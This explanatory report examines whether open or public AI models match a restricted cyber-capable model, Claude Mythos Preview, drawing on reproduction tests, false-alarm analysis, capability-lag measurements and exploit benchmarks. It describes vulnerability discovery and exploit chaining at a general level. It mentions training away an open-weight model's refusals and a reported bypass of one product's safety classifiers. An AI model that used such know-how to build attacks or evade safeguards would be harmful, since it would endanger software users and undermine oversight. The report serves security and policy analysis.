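# Does an unrestricted equal of a restricted cyber-capable AI model already exist? How the question is assessed and how it bears on release

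## What it means to ask whether an unrestricted version already exists

Some AI models can find weaknesses in software and write code to exploit them. A developer who judges such a model too dangerous for general use can restrict it by withholding it, limiting it to vetted customers, or releasing it with safeguards that block its strongest cyber abilities. How much the restriction protects people depends partly on whether attackers can already get an unrestricted equal, which is any system that gives them the same relevant ability without those limits, whoever made it.

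Whether an unrestricted equal exists became a practical question on 7 April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and kept it off general sale. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They may use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the work. Anthropic's reason for restricting access was that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that the same ability could do severe damage in hostile hands. The company expected comparable abilities to spread before long, and offered the programme as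 a head start for defenders. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer had held a model back as too dangerous for the public since OpenAI temporarily withheld GPT-2 in 2019.

Some outsiders found the decision reasonable. The software developer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the risks were credible and that giving trusted teams extra time was a fair trade-off. Others replied that the ability was already available elsewhere. Fort, whose company AISLE runs a competing system for finding flaws, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that small, cheap, openly available models reproduced much of the same analysis once his team showed them the relevant code. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the website of the security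 expert Bruce Schneier, cited that result and found no reason to think Mythos Preview was unique.

This complaint often comes with a different one, about how much harm the ability does once somebody has it. The Star's *Analysis-Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026) reports that Isaac Evans, who heads the software security firm Semgrep, accepted that the technical advance was real but thought the alarm went beyond what anyone knows about how such abilities carry over to real-world use. Whether he is right doesn't depend on how many other models can do what Mythos Preview does.

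### Finding a flaw and building an attack

Cyber security is a dual-use field because the same skills can be used to protect a system or break into it. Both start with reading code closely enough to notice where it behaves in ways its programmers did not intend. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account, that the company did not explicitly train the model for hacking. They attribute the ability to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which make the model better at both patching and attacking. They compare the model with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard defensive tool.

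Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, argues in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that two cyber abilities need to be treated separately. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness in software. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into a working attack. The most severe outcome of such an attack is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like on the target. An attacker who starts without a known weakness needs both abilities.

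Anthropic's showcase examples illustrate the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that lets a stranger crash the machine but do nothing more. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg, which Carlini and colleagues think would be hard to turn into a working exploit. But for a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, the model built an attack that gives anyone on the internet complete control of a vulnerable server. On Linux it found many memory flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans.

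The model did succeed against Linux with attacks by a user who already has an ordinary account, and these attacks show what exploit development involves. Linux loads its core at a random place in memory, so an attacker who has found a way to write to memory does not know what they are overwriting. A second flaw that lets them read memory reveals the location. The user can then combine the two flaws to take over the machine. Carlini and colleagues have nearly a dozen such chains, some of which combine four flaws.

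Most of the measured difference between Mythos Preview and earlier models lies in the second ability, exploiting flaws. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the experiment was rerun with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. These are Anthropic's own figures, but Epoch AI reached the same conclusion from about fifteen benchmarks. Epoch AI was much less sure about discovery. Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, and the large number of findings that followed Project Glasswing may be due in large part to the money that came with it. So the claim that others already have Mythos-level ability can be roughly true of finding flaws but false of exploiting them.

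Building exploits can help defenders as well as attackers, so a developer can't release a model's ability to find flaws and withhold its ability to exploit them without depriving defenders of something useful. In the FreeBSD case, Anthropic's researchers might have dismissed the flaw after reading the source code, because compilers usually insert a guard value that catches this type of overflow. The compiler had left the guard out of that function, and the researchers noticed only because the model tried to build the attack.

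### Five things "exists" can mean

People who say that an unrestricted equal already exists may mean quite different things, and evidence for one claim often has little bearing on another.

The most obvious candidate is another developer's public model. Within a month of the Glasswing announcement, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) pointed to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But a publicly sold model can still be restricted. OpenAI put strict safeguards on the public version and gave versions with fewer safeguards only to vetted defenders. Safeguards here are all the measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests: training that makes it refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), monitoring, and controls on who may hold an account. The public version of GPT-5.5 is an unrestricted equal of Mythos only to the extent that its underlying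 ability matches Mythos' and its safeguards fail.

Safeguards don't matter when comparing an open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, with a restricted model. Anyone can download its weights (the numbers that training produces), run it on their own machines and modify it, including by training away its refusals. No provider monitors how it is used or can close a user's account. The only remaining question is whether the model is capable enough to equal the restricted one.

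A company or a state may also hold a model it has not announced. Anthropic and several partners, for example, had been using Mythos Preview for weeks before 7 April. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, recounts in *Claude Mythos #2* that one observer worked out on 2 April that Anthropic was auditing open-source code with some undisclosed system. Nobody outside Anthropic and its partners could have tested it. An unannounced equal endangers only the people its holder decides to attack, at least until it leaks.

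The unrestricted equal may also be the restricted model itself, if someone steals its weights, gains a partner's access, or uses prompts to get past its safeguards. Anthropic's later public model Fable 5 is Mythos 5 behind a cautious set of classifiers, with the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answering sensitive cyber questions in its place, according to CyberScoop and the essay *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*. A reported way around those safeguards led to a US export ban that lasted less than three weeks. A bypassed model, unlike a stolen copy, still has to be tested for equality, because getting one forbidden answer out of a model is much easier than steering it undetected through a thirty-step attack. This is the only sense in which the developer's own security determines whether an equal exists.

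In the last sense, an equal could be a weaker model used by experts. Fort argues that "the moat in AI cybersecurity is the system, not the model". He splits the work into scanning a large codebase, spotting the flaw, sorting real flaws from false alarms, writing the patch and, perhaps, building the exploit. A cheap model may handle some of these stages while software and experts do the rest. Carlini and colleagues themselves report a case that supports this view. An outside research company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with human guidance, which Mythos Preview did not need. Mowshowitz answers that knowing where to look is most of the problem, and Fort concedes that his tests do not show open models finding and weaponising a flaw from start to finish. If an equal exists in this sense, it is the combination of model, software and experts, which can't be downloaded the way a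 model can.

### Equal at what, for whom, at what price and when

Each of the five also needs four qualifiers before anyone can answer yes or no. A test by the evaluation company Vals shows how much the answer can depend on the task and the price. WIRED reported the test in November 2026, and Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises it. Vals had models break into simulated company networks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, available only through a restricted programme, met about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder scenario, where the attacker has to cross from one company's network into another's, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek met 21. Someone worried about ordinary intrusions might call the two models equal, but someone worried about attacks that spread through suppliers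 probably would not. However, an attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, and one with the OpenAI model $17 to $46. An attacker could therefore buy at least five DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with the OpenAI model, which makes up for a fair amount of failure, provided that the failures do not alert the victim.

The cost of finding a flaw also depends on whether the flaw is already known. The single run in which Mythos Preview found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost just under $20,000, and nobody could have said beforehand which one would succeed. A tester who points a second model at that known flaw pays something like the smaller figure, while an attacker looking for an unknown flaw pays something like the larger one.

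Who the attacker is matters at least as much. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a remote attack in the evening and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. For an amateur, a model that needs expert guidance is no substitute for Mythos Preview. A state that employs hundreds of offensive specialists already has that guidance, so *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that Mythos poses a much greater risk than the open-weight GLM 5.2 in amateur hands but gives such a state only a small extra advantage. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Specialists' hours are scarce even for states, so a model that saves them could matter a good deal. Amateurs may also get less than the anecdote suggests, since users who tried these systems in real environments told Axios that the systems may still need considerable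 human expertise (*Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, 2026).

The date matters because other developers' models improve, defenders patch vulnerabilities, and new restricted models appear. Patching means that the same model finds less to attack if it is released later. *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final* argues that, for this reason, Mythos without safeguards would have been far more dangerous in February than some months later. In November 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers and put it at the highest risk level of its safety framework, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. A system that matches April's Mythos Preview does not necessarily match GPT-6 Cyber.

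### Marginal risk, and why the answer cuts both ways

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to a baseline. The baseline is the world without the release, including the models, tools and experts that attackers would have anyway. Total risk also includes the harm people could do with the model but could have done without it. An assessor has to say whether the baseline is today's world or the one expected in six months, when rivals may have caught up. Two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about the risk if they choose different baselines. Assessors also have to estimate marginal risk separately for each group of attackers. If one state secretly has a comparable model, a release adds less risk from that state, but the state's model doesn't change the added risk from a criminal gang that lacks access to it.

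In April the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted by Mowshowitz, guessed that publishing the weights of Mythos would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that offering it as a public service with hastily built safeguards would cause tens of billions. He had low confidence in both figures and noted that he is not a cyber expert. If an open-weight equal had already been available, much of the damage in either case would have happened anyway, and the release would have added little.

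An existing equal weakens the case for withholding a model. It also makes withholding more harmful, since the limits bind people who follow rules. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports a complaint from some security researchers that OpenAI's restrictions leave defenders worse off than attackers who run open-weight models with the guardrails removed. This strengthens the case for equipping defenders, though what they need depends on the type of equal. If it is a public model, defenders can use it too, and they need money and staff. If it is a secret model or a stolen copy, they can't use it, and access to the restricted model may be the only way to keep up.

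If no equal exists, the restriction gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. A post reproduced by Mediafax describes a paper that compared 13 large firms with access to the model against Chinese technology firms without it. Relative to the Chinese firms, the number of flaws the 13 disclosed rose by an estimated 120%, or roughly 36 extra per firm a month on a base of 29. The estimated increase fell to about 40% when the comparison was with large firms from elsewhere, and even that may not be due to the model, because Anthropic chose the participants.

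According to Anthropic's own update, however, the slow part by then was verifying, disclosing and patching flaws, not finding them, so giving more defenders a better search tool may mostly add to the backlog. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was, and anyone who has not yet installed it remains exposed until they do. An unrestricted equal that can build exploits shortens the time those users have, while one that can only find flaws adds little to the danger because the patch already reveals the flaw.

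## Can public models reproduce what the restricted model did?

Most people who say that an unrestricted equal already exists rely on a reproduction test, which checks whether another model can achieve a result that the restricted model achieved first. The tester picks a published result and a rival model, decides how much of the answer to reveal, runs the rival, and counts hits and false alarms. Each choice can change the outcome, so two honest testers can start from the same flaw and reach opposite conclusions.

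Nearly everyone involved also has a commercial interest in the results. AISLE, Vidoc Security and Semgrep, which ran the best-known tests, all sell security tools that wrap AI models in their own software, so they gain if customers believe that the software matters more than the model. Anthropic sells the restricted model and gains if customers believe that no other model is nearly as capable. It may also have had a second reason to restrict access. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. These interests influence which tests people run and what they put in the headline, though they don't make anyone's numbers wrong.

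### What a rival would have to match

Anthropic's broadest comparison covers about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, a programme that continuously fuzzes widely used software. Together the projects have roughly 7,000 entry points, places where a tester can feed data into the code. Carlini and colleagues gave each model one run per entry point and used a five-tier scale to grade the worst crash it could cause. The scale runs from a basic crash (tier 1) to a complete hijack of the program's control flow (tier 5), where the attacker decides what the program does next.

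Two of Anthropic's earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times and tier 2 about 100 times. Each caused a single crash at tier 3 and none higher. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2 and a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and it fully hijacked ten separate targets, all fully patched.

Mythos Preview caused a little more than twice as many low-tier crashes as either older model. Extra runs might close some of that gap, since each model had only one try per entry point. Mythos Preview also reached tier 5 ten times, while the older models never did. A rival model can't match that result just by pointing out suspicious lines of code.

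*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that external researchers had no access to Mythos Preview and had to work with public models. They therefore compare their model's output with what Anthropic published about Mythos Preview, which covers only a sample of the flaws it found. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their account, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of those flaws, and Anthropic would not describe the rest. Anthropic also chose which examples to highlight. If those are harder than average, another model could fail on them and still find many of the others.

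Another drawback of testing on published flaws is that a model trained after the announcement may repeat the answer from its training data. Anthropic gives this as a reason it moved its own testing to undiscovered flaws. The problem is small for tests run in April on models that already existed, but it grows with each newer model.

### How much of the answer the tester gives away

Fort and his team at AISLE gave the models the most hints. They extracted the vulnerable function from FreeBSD's code, explained that it handles data arriving over the network, and asked eight models to assess it. Each model had one attempt and no tools. All eight spotted the flaw, a buffer overflow, in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The smallest model, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of text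 that providers bill for).

The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Finding it requires noticing that the code compares two numbers incorrectly when they are about two billion apart. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, recovered the whole chain of reasoning. Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, got most of it. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw perfectly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure. Some prompts contained hints, such as advice to think about what happens when a number grows too large and wraps around. Fort calls the results an upper bound on what these models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

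His team then asked the models how an attacker might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, and told them which of the system's usual defences were missing. The models replied with sensible plans. The full attack needs more than 1,000 bytes, but the overflow leaves room for about 304. Mythos Preview had split its attack across 15 network requests. None of the other models proposed this, though several suggested different ways around the limit, including a shorter attack that first gains administrator rights and then does the remaining work. AISLE did not run any of these plans. The plans are some evidence that cheap models can reason about exploits, but Anthropic's claim was about exploits that work.

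Vidoc Security gave its models less help in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, which tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 inside an open-source coding agent, a program that lets a model read files and run commands. The testers chose the vulnerable file. The model under test then divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk and could consult the rest of the project. Vidoc states that the model, not the staff, chose the line ranges in the prompts, so the prompts revealed less than they appear to.

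Both models found the FreeBSD flaw in all three runs, along with a flaw in the cryptography library Botan that let a forged certificate pass as trusted. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly identified the flaws in FFmpeg and in wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model identified a missing check in the right function but described it as a length check. The code actually fails to check whether the hash algorithm suits the type of key, so a maintainer who acted on the model's report might have fixed the wrong thing.

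Vidoc claims in its headline that it reproduced Anthropic's findings. Of the ten pairings of a model with a flaw in its table, five are exact matches. Vidoc did not attempt the FreeBSD exploit, and it concedes that any real gap probably lies there.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled version at University College London. They took six flaws with public patches that they could link to Mythos Preview, four confidently and the rest by inference from who had written the fix. Each model got the vulnerable file, tools for reading it, and no description of the flaw, with three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in five of its 18 attempts, finding the FreeBSD flaw every time and one of the FFmpeg flaws twice. Kimi K2 proposed 21 candidates, and none was right.

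A third model, labelled Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded once. However, the methods section lists its identifier as claude-opus-4-20250514, which suggests the model was Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. Its score is therefore weak evidence about newer Claude models.

| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The vulnerable function, with context and some hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models recovered the full chain |
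| Vidoc Security | The vulnerable file, in chunks the model chose | Opus 4.6 3/3, GPT-5.4 3/3 | Opus 4.6 3/3, GPT-5.4 0/3 |
| David and Gervais | The vulnerable file or files | GPT-5.5 3/3, "Opus 4.7" 1/3, Kimi K2 0/3 | 0/3 for all three models |

Kimi K2's results show how much the help matters. It found the FreeBSD flaw when Fort's team gave it the function, but missed it in all three attempts when David and Gervais gave it the files. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but more likely Fort's team made the task much easier by picking one function out of almost 3,000 lines. David and Gervais report that models typically quickly settled on another plausible weakness in the same file. A real search of the FreeBSD kernel covers about 35,000 files.

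Their test may also understate what the models can do because it limited elicitation, the effort a tester puts into prompts, tools and computing budget to bring out a model's ability. Each stage ended after 15 minutes or 30 tool uses, whereas Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. A model that fails three short attempts might succeed at least once in a thousand.

### What false alarms cost

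If every sample in a test is vulnerable, a model that calls everything vulnerable gets a perfect score. Soon after Fort published, a reader named Chase Brower gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort called this a fair test and ran both versions through his models three times each. GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 raised a false alarm on the repaired code in every run, usually on the grounds that a length could be negative, which FreeBSD's code rules out.

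False alarms do more harm as the search gets larger. Suppose a tool examines 7,000 locations, about as many as in Anthropic's comparison, and finds all ten that contain a serious flaw. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it also produces about 70 spurious reports, so one report in eight is real. With a rate of 20%, it produces about 1,400, and one report in 141 is real. If each report takes a person an hour to check, checking them all takes two working weeks at the 1% rate and 35 at the 20% rate.

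The rates from Fort's test don't carry over directly to a search like this, because a repaired function looks far more like a flawed one than ordinary code does. False alarms are also less of a problem for attackers than for defenders, because an attacker can stop at the first report that leads to a working attack, while a maintainer has to deal with every report.

A program can check whether some reported flaws are real. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors while software runs, so that a model could prove a flaw by triggering it. Opus 4.6, a public model, sent 112 bugs to Firefox after this kind of check, and all of them were real. That supports the sceptics, because anybody can use the same tool. But the model still has to construct an input that triggers the error, and the tool can't confirm flaws like the one in Botan, which accepts a bad certificate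 without crashing. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview raises few false alarms partly because it is good at building exploits, since a working exploit shows that the flaw is real.

### Replacing a clever search with a cheap one

The sceptics' best reply is that ordinary software can supply the missing search. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a scanner of about 1,700 lines of code that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, without anyone telling the model where to look. The model first writes a short briefing on the file, noting where untrusted data comes in and which blocks of memory have a fixed size. In a second request, it uses the briefing to look for flaws. It then reviews each suspected flaw over several rounds, in which it can search the rest of the code, and discards those that appear to be false alarms.

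Fort's team first tried the scanner on the file with the known FreeBSD flaw. Across six models, the scanner found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm on the repaired version in only one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong about the repaired function every time, was now right about it every time, but it now missed the real flaw in one of three runs.

The team then ran the scanner over the whole FreeBSD kernel, 7.5 million lines, using GPT-5.4-nano, the cheapest model in OpenAI's range. After ten hours, several hundred suspected flaws had survived the review, equal to roughly 1% to 3% of the number of files. The team sorted them by confidence, examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants, and found that several were real. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug in the same part of the code as Mythos Preview's showcase flaw. The scan also found a memory error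 about 26 years old, though whether an attacker could use it seems to depend on how the machine is set up. The team spent under $100 on model use for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the tests on known flaws, not counting labor.

This is a good answer to the objection that cheap models only succeed when someone shows them the right snippet. The quality of the search is less clear, because the team did not examine most of the surviving reports and nobody knows how many were real. Fort also expects that this simple scanner would miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full product has found. AISLE says the full product matched Mythos in FreeBSD discoveries in April, but it says so on a page that also invites sceptical readers to try the product.

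Other people have had similar results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner over about 50 FreeBSD files with two open-weight models on local hardware. Both seemed to miss the known flaw at first. A rerun found it among many false positives, and clearbluejar had to change the software to make it stand out. *Code-Augur* (2026) reports that a more elaborate system running the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a wolfSSL bug that Mythos had reported first. According to Aspen Digital, a policy programme, the security researcher Niels Provos replicated Mythos findings using his own software with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

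This evidence makes a strong case that public models inside good software can find many of the same flaws, but it doesn't show that the software is what sets Mythos Preview apart. Anthropic's own search program is simple. It ranks files by how promising they look, starts one agent on each, and has a final agent throw out trivial reports. Opus 4.6 also had Anthropic's engineering behind it, but it hijacked none of the targets in the crash comparison.

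### What Mythos found in curl

curl, a program for transferring data over the internet, offers a test in the other direction. Instead of giving a public model something Mythos had found, someone gave Mythos code that public tools had already searched. Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, describes the result in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He does not sell a competing scanner, which makes him a more neutral witness than most.

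Over the previous eight to ten months, tools from AISLE, Zeropath and OpenAI had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, probably including a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. In May a person with access to Mythos scanned about 178,000 lines of the code and sent Stenberg the report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any false positives. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos finds flaws significantly better than the earlier tools, and he called the excitement "primarily marketing".

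He also points out that the earlier tools ran when the easy bugs were still there to find. Epoch AI suggests that they had already found everything Mythos would otherwise have found. That may be true, but curl still had many flaws. Stenberg expected the project's count for 2026 to reach 30 by the middle of the year, and his *curl on OSS-Scanner* puts it at 81 by November. Some of those flaws may be in newer code, but many were probably there in May, when the Mythos scan missed them. This counts against the idea that Mythos can find flaws that no other tool can, and it also shows that a single scan settles little. Because the scan found no memory-safety flaws, curl provides no evidence either way about building exploits.

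In November Anthropic's free scanning service sent curl another 45 supposed vulnerabilities, without saying which model had found them. The curl team confirmed five, all of low severity. It classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it warned about. Whether this is a good result depends on what counts as a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is 89% if only vulnerabilities count as hits, but 9% if any real defect does. Anyone who gives a single false-alarm figure for a reproduction test has also chosen between these definitions, and that choice can matter more than the choice of model.

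### From one benchmark to "China has matched Anthropic"

The boldest claim of a match with Mythos began with a test that did not include it. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (June 2026) reported how well various models find insecure direct object references. This flaw occurs when a website lets a user fetch a record by its number without checking that the record belongs to them. The user can then see somebody else's data by changing the number in the address. Nothing crashes and no single line of code looks dangerous, so the flaw is hard to detect with automated tools.

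Semgrep scored the models by F1, which combines precision (the share of reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws that the model reports). F1 is twice the product of the two divided by their sum, so a model needs both to be high to score well. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), scored 39%. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer Opus models. A score of 39% could mean that a model misses about six in ten real flaws and that about six in ten of its reports are wrong.

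The software around the model made a bigger difference than the model did. GPT-5.5 scored 20% without Semgrep's own system and 61% with it. The system lists the places where an application receives requests and directs the model to them. Semgrep sells the system, but the result fits what AISLE and Vidoc found. Semgrep described the comparison as "one task, one dataset, one run", so a two-point lead over Opus 4.6 could easily be chance.

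Three days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that Semgrep and another company, Graphistry, had found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at finding vulnerabilities and investigating incidents. The US models Axios named, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were both public. The Wall Street Journal then ran the headline "China Has Matched Anthropic in Cybersecurity, Resetting AI Race", but the article's opening paragraph claimed a match with Mythos only "in some cybersecurity scenarios".

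Mowshowitz, in *WSJ Article Claiming China Has Matched Anthropic Is Obvious Nonsense*, replied that those scenarios could be called "the easy ones". Many models can identify a given flaw if someone points them at the right code and spends enough. He thinks Mythos stands apart because it finds flaws at scale without being pointed at them and then combines several into a working attack. He says that GLM-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 can't do this at anything like the same level of difficulty.

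He is right about the headline. Semgrep's result implies a match with Mythos only if Mythos does no better than the public Claude models at this task, which Semgrep did not measure. The exploit figures also support him. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* gives Mythos Preview 57.2 on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, and GLM-5.2 21.4. He probably claims too much about discovery. AISLE's scanner found new flaws in FreeBSD using a model far weaker than GLM-5.2, without anyone pointing it at them, although people had to sort through the results.

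The stronger claim, that GLM-5.2 had matched Mythos, spread anyway. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, told security professionals that GLM-5.2 had "just matched Mythos on bug-finding" and cited Semgrep's benchmark and the Journal as independent reports that agreed. He also acknowledged that nobody had verified some of Zhipu's broader claims, partly because outside researchers could not always get access to Mythos to test it. Uren (2026) stated the policy conclusion in his title, *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a US model from December 2025.

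In July, Semgrep audited its benchmark on the hardest of its code repositories and found no sign that the models were gaming the test. In August, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reported that Zhipu's next model detected flaws about as well as Opus 4.8 for a seventh of the price, though its results varied from run to run for reasons Semgrep could not yet explain. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna ranked highest, and Semgrep concluded that open-weight and cheaper models had not caught up with them on detection.

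## Measuring how far other models trail

To estimate how long a restriction keeps an ability from attackers, testers measure capability lag, the time between a leading model's release and the release of another model that matches it on the same tests. A reproduction test can't show this because it only checks whether another model can repeat a result. Most published measurements of lag compare open-weight models, mainly Chinese ones, with the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

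### From test scores to months

To measure a lag, a tester gives every model the same tasks, tools and token budget. The tester also needs the closed models with their safeguards switched off, because refusals would otherwise count as failures. The tester then finds the earlier leading model whose score the trailing model matches. The lag is the number of months between their release dates.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first measurement of this kind, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI first gave the models 70 narrow tasks, each testing one skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak cryptography or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks need only a general technical background, while eight need more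 than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier, in February. The four-month lag held at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

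AISI then tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a cyber range, a simulated network in which a model has to find its own way from one machine to the next. This range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

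The open-weight models trailed further on the ranges. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI can't tell from the step count whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. AISI also has only a few ranges, so it treats this result as weaker evidence than the results from the 70 tasks.

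AISI's main estimate of the lag is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The lag has probably narrowed, but the two figures are not fully comparable, because the older one covers models released over nine months and the newer one mostly reflects GLM-5.2's results on two kinds of test. DeepSeek V4-Pro fits the newer range only on the narrow tasks. On The Last Ones, it scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading cyber model even when it was new.

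A lag measured this way is also smallest on the day the open-weight model comes out. Closed developers then keep releasing models, and the lag grows until the next open-weight release. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Anthropic's partners had already been using Mythos Preview for more than two months.

Although the other models trail in ability, they cost less to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker for whom the older level of ability is enough would therefore pay about 40% of the original price with GLM-5.2 and about 2% with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

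### Partial credit and finished attacks

ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, isolates exploit development, which neither of AISI's measurements does. This is the ability that most set Mythos Preview apart. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It then has 300 turns to build the most powerful attack it can.

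A program checks each attack for 16 capabilities, ranked from least to most advanced. At the lower levels, the attack reaches the faulty code and makes it crash. At higher levels, it can read and write memory inside a sandbox, a walled-off area meant to keep a flaw in V8 from endangering the rest of the browser. The attack must then break out of the sandbox, and at the highest level it can run arbitrary code.

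*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the test, reports that every model could trigger the flaws but only Mythos Preview could reliably escape the sandbox. Over six trials, it achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model achieved this even once with the standard software.

In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on ExploitBench and The Last Ones, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. In their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. However, Kimi K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on 20 of them on average.

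Kimi K3's 32% is the share of capabilities it gained across all the flaws, not the share of flaws for which it built a working attack. On average, it gained about five of the 16 capabilities per flaw, and GLM-5.2 gained about four. For an attacker who wants to run code on a victim's machine, the number of finished attacks matters more than the percentage, and Kimi K3 had made no progress on that measure.

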